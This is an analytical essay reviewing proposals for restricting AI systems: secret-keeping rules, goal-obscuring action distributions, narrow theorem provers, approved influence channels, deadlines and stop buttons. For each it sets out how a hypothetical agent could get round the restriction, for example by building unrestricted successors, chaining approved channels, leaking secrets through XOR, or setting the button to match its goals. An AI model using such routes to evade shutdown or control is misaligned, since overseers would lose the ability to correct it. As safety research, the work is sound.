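If the input includes the secret, the repair allows only policies that ignore the input, either by always doing the same thing or by choosing at random. Suppose the AI behaves differently on two inputs, x and y. If they contain different secrets, the AI's behaviour is evidence about the secret to an onlooker who knows that the input is x or y. If they contain the same secret, take a third input, z, with a different one. The AI's behaviour on z must differ from its behaviour on x or on y, and the same argument works for that pair.

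Database researchers had already reached a similar result. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that this is impossible in general for any useful database. In their example, somebody knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but knows little about Gross's height until a database gives the average. Their proof uses XOR to combine a secret with something useful that the database reveals. They note that a database is safe if it returns nothing or only random noise.

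Dwork and Naor concluded that any privacy guarantee has to account for what the onlooker already knows. Hobson's repair could do this by replacing "an arbitrary function of the input" with a list of things onlookers might know. If the list includes the coin but not s XOR r, the condition blocks the XOR trick and allows the weather report. But the list has to be complete, and an AI that can score higher by leaking the secret has a reason to look for anything missing from it.

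### Choosing the secret at random

Hobson prefers to avoid the problems with the prior by using a secret that has no connection with anything else. The designers start with a very wide set of worlds, perhaps all computable ones, and rescale the prior to make every value of the secret equally likely. Rescaling wouldn't be enough by itself. If the password were a dog's name, the dog would still answer to it even if every name were equally likely. To remove such links, the designers then use a quantum random number as the secret in the real world.

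If the designers lock the number in a vault or delete it, the AI acts like an ordinary expected utility maximiser despite the rule. If they use the number to change part of the world, that part becomes "semi-invisible" to the AI. For example, if they use it to choose which of 100 boxes to put a key in, the AI can act on the fact that one of the boxes contains a key, but not on which one.

This solves the flatland problem, because a random number contains no information about physics. It doesn't solve the burglar problem if the number is a door code, since a burglar who always counts up from 0 still gets in only when the code is low. The XOR trick and the unrestricted successor also remain problems. Nobody can choose human psychology or the human genome at random, so this version works for passwords and hidden keys but not for the knowledge that would make an AI most dangerous.

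### Removing the knowledge instead

AI developers have tried to stop models from learning dangerous information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The models' scores on one kind of test fell to chance, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the information when the prompt included a passage with the answer, whereas Hobson's AI couldn't act on the secret no matter where it found it. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts how a trained model processes harmful text, came closer to Hobson's aim, because those models did badly even when given the passage. However, further training on harmless text quickly undid it. Filtering lasted longer in these tests, but it isn't permanent either. Maiwald and colleagues restored their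 largest protein model's lost abilities with less than $80 of further training on the missing data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that for information with both good and harmful uses, what matters is what a model does for its users, not what it knows. They still consider filtering safer for now, because the methods that act on a finished model are so weak. Hobson's rule applies directly to what the AI does, but Hobson gives no method for training a model to follow it.

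## Limiting what an AI optimises

The secret-keeping AI may pursue its goal in any way, as long as none of its actions depend on one particular fact. Hobson has also proposed restricting how an AI pursues its goal, by making its behaviour unpredictable, confining it to mathematics, or letting it act only through approved routes.

### Unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know the goal

An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples would both benefit from getting more money and computers and disabling their off switches. Writers on AI safety call such steps instrumental, and fear them because an AI with the wrong goal would take them too. Hobson's *Instrumental ignoring AI, Dumb but not useless* treats a step as instrumental if somebody could predict it without knowing the AI's goal, and proposes an agent that never takes such steps.

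The designers choose a probability g(u) for each possible goal u, and a probability h(a) for each action a. The AI then needs a rule f(a | o, u), which gives the chance that it takes action a after observing o if its goal is u. For every observation and every action, the rule must satisfy

Σ g(u) · f(a | o, u) = h(a), summing over all goals u.

An onlooker who doesn't know the goal expects the same mixture of actions whatever the AI has seen. Among the rules that meet this condition, the AI uses the one with the highest expected utility, averaged over the goals.

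Hobson argues that the design is safe because a random goal produces a random, and therefore harmless, action, so people only have to choose a goal better than chance would. The formula gives a more exact limit of h(a)/g(u) on f(a | o, u), because no term in the sum can exceed the total. If the designers pick one goal from 1,024 equally likely ones, which takes ten bits, no action becomes more than 1,024 times as likely as it would be at random. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance at random would then have at most about a one-in-a-million chance.

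The limit applies equally to useful actions. A random string of characters is almost never a working program, and multiplying the chance of getting one by 1,024 doesn't help much. One commenter worried that this was "sponge alignment", a name for proposals that are safe only because the system does nothing useful. The reply accepted that the current version is dumb, but said it can still choose between two plans, and that its optimisation can't exceed the selection people put into its goal. A longer and more detailed goal would allow more optimisation, but also more harm if the details were wrong.

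The rule also prevents the AI from using common sense. Suppose a robot can step forwards or backwards, h gives each a one-half chance, and there is a pit in front of it. Stepping back is better for almost every goal, but under the rule the robot must step into the pit for half of the goals, weighted by g. As a partial remedy, Hobson proposes connecting the AI to simple hard-coded functions for walking and picking things up, instead of to the motors. A robot with a random goal would then walk to random places and pick up random objects rather than thrash on the floor. In effect, the designers decide in advance which instrumental skills the robot can use, whatever its goal.

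Instrumental actions can still happen, as a small example shows. The numbers are how much each action is worth under each goal:

| Action | Paperclip goal | Staple goal |
|---|---|---|
| Seize a steel mill | 10 | 10 |
| Build a paperclip machine | 3 | 0 |
| Build a staple machine | 0 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary agent seizes the mill under either goal. If the two goals are equally likely and h gives each action a one-quarter chance, Hobson's agent seizes it a quarter of the time on average. The protection comes from h, so the designers have to make sure dangerous actions are rare in it.

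A commenter noticed that the result also depends on the units of utility. Doubling every number in the paperclip column wouldn't change an ordinary agent's choices, but in Hobson's design it gives the paperclip goal more weight. The best rule then has the AI seize the mill half the time if its goal is paperclips and never if its goal is staples. The commenter suggested putting all goals on a common scale, but the result would depend on which scale was used. The commenter then suggested choosing the rule by bargaining between the goals, which first requires a solution to bargaining.

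Hobson found a different failure when people run the AI many times with the same goal. Suppose each run outputs a 0 or 1. Over millions of runs, an AI with the paperclip goal could write the code of a paperclip maximiser, while an AI with the staple goal would write the same code with every bit reversed. Each bit looks like a coin flip to somebody who doesn't know the goal, so every run passes. Hobson thought this was a real problem, at least for AIs that know all about the past and future. He guessed that a decision theory in which an agent chooses for all its copies at once might fix it.

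A commenter suggested applying the rule to whole policies instead of single actions, which seems to work in this example. If h makes all strings of a million bits equally likely, choosing between two equally likely goals can at most double the chance of any one string, so that chance remains negligible. But the designers then have to treat every run, including any that somebody else starts later, as part of one decision.

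### A prover that knows only mathematics

*Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, which Hobson posted in March 2023, restricts the AI's subject matter instead. It describes a model that outputs only formal proofs, starting from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Humans type in definitions but no proofs. They define a gradient, for example, in terms of limits, limits in terms of real numbers, and so on back to sets. The model trains by generating random grammatical statements and trying to prove or disprove them.

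Computer programs are also mathematical objects, so humans can add definitions for Lisp, a programming language. The model can then try to determine whether a program will behave in a particular way. The programmers give the model a toy problem and search for short programs that solve it and about which the model can prove many short theorems. Hobson hoped that, with some adjustment, this search would find interesting AI designs and theorems about how they behave.

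In the exchange about papers from the future, Razied raised the difficulty that nobody knows which theorems to ask a prover for. This approach avoids it because the search selects the theorems, while humans choose the definitions, the toy problem and the filters. Hobson suggested discarding theorems that also hold for trivial programs, that take only a few lines to prove, or that a separately trained model a tenth of the size can prove.

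These filters remove easy theorems, but a hard theorem can still be dull. For example, a program might contain a 300-digit number and print its two prime factors. The theorem that it does so could be too hard for the small model and still teach us nothing about AI. A person must also define each concept before Hobson's model can work on it, and choosing the definitions may be even harder. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says that researchers trying to understand agents mathematically are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

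Hobson expected that asking the model questions would be safe because it would know little about human psychology, quantum physics or the processor it runs on. Training would reward it for answering questions, and it would gain almost nothing from guessing who was asking. But he warned that it was "ABSOLUTELY NOT SAFE" to give large amounts of computing power to the programs the model found, and advised people only to read them and to have nothing installed that could run them.

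That precaution is incomplete. A proof that program X prints a certain text can list X's steps, which amounts to running X. If X contains an agent, the theorem may include a message from that agent to the reader. The designers would also have to exclude theorems about long outputs, or at least check the content of those outputs.

### Search without an agent

Hobson's cartoon guide of July 2020 shows how one could search for a good answer using only mathematical questions. Suppose a formula scores every string of n bits, perhaps by treating the string as the design of an engine and calculating its efficiency. Trying every string takes 2^n questions. The guide instead asks a logical inductor, which gives a reasonable estimate even for a quantity it can't calculate, about its own future performance:

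1. Start with an empty string.
2. Ask for the best score the inductor expects to reach if the next bit is 0 and it chooses the remaining bits by this same method.
3. Ask the same question for 1.
4. Add the bit with the higher estimate, and repeat until the string is complete.

A string of 100 bits takes 200 questions instead of about 10^30. The wording of the questions matters. Suppose a string scores 100 if it is a 1 followed by the correct answer to a very hard puzzle, 0 if it is a 1 followed by a wrong answer, and 99 if it starts with 0. The best string starts with 1, but if the inductor has only a 10% chance of solving the puzzle, the expected score from starting with 1 is 10, so the method chooses 0 and scores 99.

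A commenter asked why the inductor doesn't return a whole probability distribution, since one question would then be enough. The reply was that even writing one down might take exponential computing power. The method in the guide also takes that much because each question is so hard, and the hope was to find a similar but faster method.

Hobson returned to this kind of search in the 2025 comment on 3-SAT. Altair had predicted that there is a natural class of "non-fooming powerful optimizers", systems that search well without rapidly improving themselves. Hobson offered the very fast 3-SAT solver as an example. To prove a theorem with it, a user gives each bit of a possible proof its own variable and writes the proof checker's rules as conditions. Any assignment of values that satisfies all the conditions is a valid proof.

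Hobson added that an empty Python prompt is already, in a sense, a corrigible AI (one that accepts correction), since it does whatever people tell it to. Hobson felt that this was missing something but found it hard to say what. One thing missing is help with specifying the request. A fast solver finds whatever meets the stated conditions, so if somebody asks for a plan that makes a simulated company rich and doesn't rule out fraud, the plan may involve fraud.

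### What happened in 2026

A commenter on Hobson's 2023 post remarked that theorem proving by machine learning seemed to have advanced little since 2019. By October 2026, AI was proving major open conjectures. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, reports that OpenAI tried a new model on about 4,000 open problems, with about three hours of heavy computing on each, and released 372 results, some with computer-checked proofs in the language Lean. This was OpenAI's latest general-purpose model, not a prover trained on set theory. Hobson's narrow model was supposed to be safe because it knew so little about people, and general models don't have that protection.

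Hobson's plan also ends with humans reading the results, and the same release showed how hard that can be. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. Moshkovitz spent most of the next few weeks on it with several leading colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, and could then explain it in two talks. People can learn from such proofs, but in this case they needed help from a general AI, the kind of system that Hobson's design leaves out.

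Another of Hobson's recommendations has held up well. In the discussion with Razied, Hobson advised having a human read the formal theorem, if not its proof, because a checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement somebody typed. Szeider read the formal statement of a result that OpenAI announced on 26 October, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The statement correctly expressed the intended result, although with a weaker bound than the paper's.

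That result concerned 3-SAT itself. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. It is false, as Cook (2026) reported the next day in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, called OpenAI's refutation the week's big news. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. The algorithm runs in 2^o(n) time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. It also counts all the solutions, and Anthropic formalised the result in Lean.

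Neither refutation provides the solver that Hobson imagined. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. A solver whose running time grew only as a fixed power of n would show that P equals NP, but whether P equals NP is still unknown. AI became good at proving theorems without anything like such a solver.

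### Only through channels that people built

In a short post that began "Alignment crazy idea", Hobson proposed letting an AI exert influence only through channels that somebody had optimised to carry it. An AI with a robot body could use the wires and motors because engineers designed them to carry commands. It couldn't use row-hammer, an attack in which repeatedly accessing one part of a memory chip causes electrical interference that changes bits in a neighbouring part, because nobody designed the chip to carry influence that way.

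The commenter TekhneMakre asked how anyone would detect that something is "optimized to convey optimization", or even say what a channel is. Evolution optimises things too, so the rule might let an AI engineer a virus that kills everyone. TekhneMakre also asked whether an AI that sets off a nuclear bomb is sending optimisation through the air in the shockwave. If so, the rule forbids a great deal, and if not, TekhneMakre doubted that the AI could do anything important.

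Hobson was trying to find a definition of optimisation as solid as the mathematical definition of information, but so far had only "a fuzzy intuition". Whether the shockwave counts would depend on why the AI wanted it. He argued that viruses optimise their own spread rather than human deaths, so a redesigned virus would be a modified product of optimisation, not a channel for it. TekhneMakre replied that a virus's ability to enter cells and take over their machinery is a channel, since natural selection acts through it. Hobson said "Yeah, probably", but added that the AI could use it only if a human had deliberately built a channel leading to it, so the AI couldn't invent a DNA printer, for instance.

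However, companies already make DNA to order, so an AI that can send emails and make payments may not need to invent a way to make it. Language is an even more awkward case, because people have spent centuries making speeches and advertisements better at changing what others do. An AI that used them to manipulate people would seem to comply with the rule.

Hobson thought a bigger flaw was that approved channels can join up. One person builds a channel from A to B, another builds one from B to C, and so on, until there is a route from A to Z that nobody wants or knows about. In Hobson's example, one person gives the AI internet access, and somebody else runs a website that lets any visitor execute code. Hobson wasn't sure whether this counted as a failure and wanted to see the mathematics before deciding.

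A rough calculation suggests that the gap would be serious. Suppose an organisation has 500 systems and approves 1,000 one-way links between randomly chosen pairs, an average of two outgoing links per system. In large random networks of this kind, about 80% of systems can each reach about 80% of the others, so the 1,000 approvals would open roughly 160,000 routes. Requiring approval for each complete route would close the gap, but people would then have to review far more routes than links.

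### Deadlines

Another way to limit an AI is to make it care only about what happens before some date. Hobson pointed out that such an agent, like the secret-keeping AI, can build a successor without the limit. The first agent places no value on what the successor does after the date, so even a small saving in effort gives it enough reason to leave the deadline out.

The deadline may not stop the original agent either, because it can never be quite sure of the time. Suppose it is 99.9999% confident that the deadline has passed. If the deadline has passed, nothing the agent does matters to it, so it acts on the one-in-a-million chance that its clock is wrong and keeps working. A penalty for each action would stop it only if the penalty exceeded a millionth of what it could gain if the clock were wrong. Hobson also wondered whether the agent would spend forever looking for time travel, since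 changing the past would be the only way left to improve its score.

### A button that switches goals

A stop button lets people decide when to shut an AI down, instead of setting the date in advance. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an agent searching for ways to make paperclips has reason to remove a shutdown function that leads to fewer paperclips. In *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, Hobson tried to solve this by having the AI believe that the button has a fixed 50% chance of being pressed, whatever anyone does. The AI then has no reason to guard the button or press it, but it will repair a broken circuit to find out whether somebody has pressed the button.

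Hobson later marked the design obsolete because the false belief leads to bad bets. Suppose a bet costs 1 unit and pays 3 if somebody presses the button. The AI believes the chance of a press is 50%, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5. If the real chance is 1%, the bet is worth 0.01 × 3 − 1 = −0.97.

In September 2023, Hobson asked readers what was wrong with a version that uses true probabilities. The AI has one goal if nobody presses the button and another if somebody does. Giving all the weight to the first goal makes an unpressed button better for the AI, and giving it all to the second makes a pressed one better. An intermediate weighting should give a policy for which the two are equally good, and an AI with that policy shouldn't use resources to influence whether the button is pressed. Because a policy covers everything the AI sets in motion, the argument was supposed to cover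 its successors too.

A commenter applied the idea to the example of a robot that fetches coffee and might step on a cat unless somebody switches it off. In Hobson's own analysis, the robot seemed to choose at random between two options. It would step on the cat in both, and in one it would also disable the switch.

An edit to the question calls the whole approach "irreparably flawed" for a more general reason. Suppose the AI wants paperclips if the button stays unpressed and staples if somebody presses it. The button has a 50% chance of being pressed, and a coin flip decides whether the AI receives paperclips or staples. In one scenario, the AI can build a machine that sets the coin to match the button, so that it always receives what it wants. In the other, it can build a machine that sets the button to match the coin, so that it always wants what it receives.

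Both machines give a 50% chance of an unpressed button with paperclips and a 50% chance of a pressed button with staples. The first is harmless, while the second takes the button away from the humans. A rule based only on actions, probabilities and utilities can't distinguish between them, so changing the weights can't help. Hobson concluded that the design must account for cause and effect.

The commenter johnswentworth defended a design that combines two subagents. One assumes that the button is pressed and the other that it isn't, and neither believes its actions can affect the button. Hobson first offered a counterexample, then accepted that it had treated the button's state as ordinary evidence rather than as something set from outside. Two objections remained. The first is that the subagents believe in a button that presses itself, so the design can't give a coherent probability that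 anyone will press it. This is close to the problem with using a fixed 50% belief, an approach Hobson had already abandoned. The second is that the subagents have no incentive to give humans access to the real button.

Hobson's "fuse" uses false beliefs instead. The AI works out its best action twice, once assuming the stop button works and once assuming it does nothing, and shuts down if the answers differ. One commenter expected it to shut down constantly, because an AI that assumes the button works will usually plan to stop anyone from pressing it. Hobson agreed, but had in mind a small task, such as putting one block on another, in a fairly secure box, where simply doing the task would be the best plan under either assumption.

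The same test can protect a password. One copy of the AI is certain that a door's code is 1234, and another is certain that it is 5678. If they ever choose different actions, at least one was trying to open the door, and both shut down. Hobson noted that the door has to be the easiest way out, or both copies will choose to climb through a window. They could also both ask a passer-by who knows the code to let them out.
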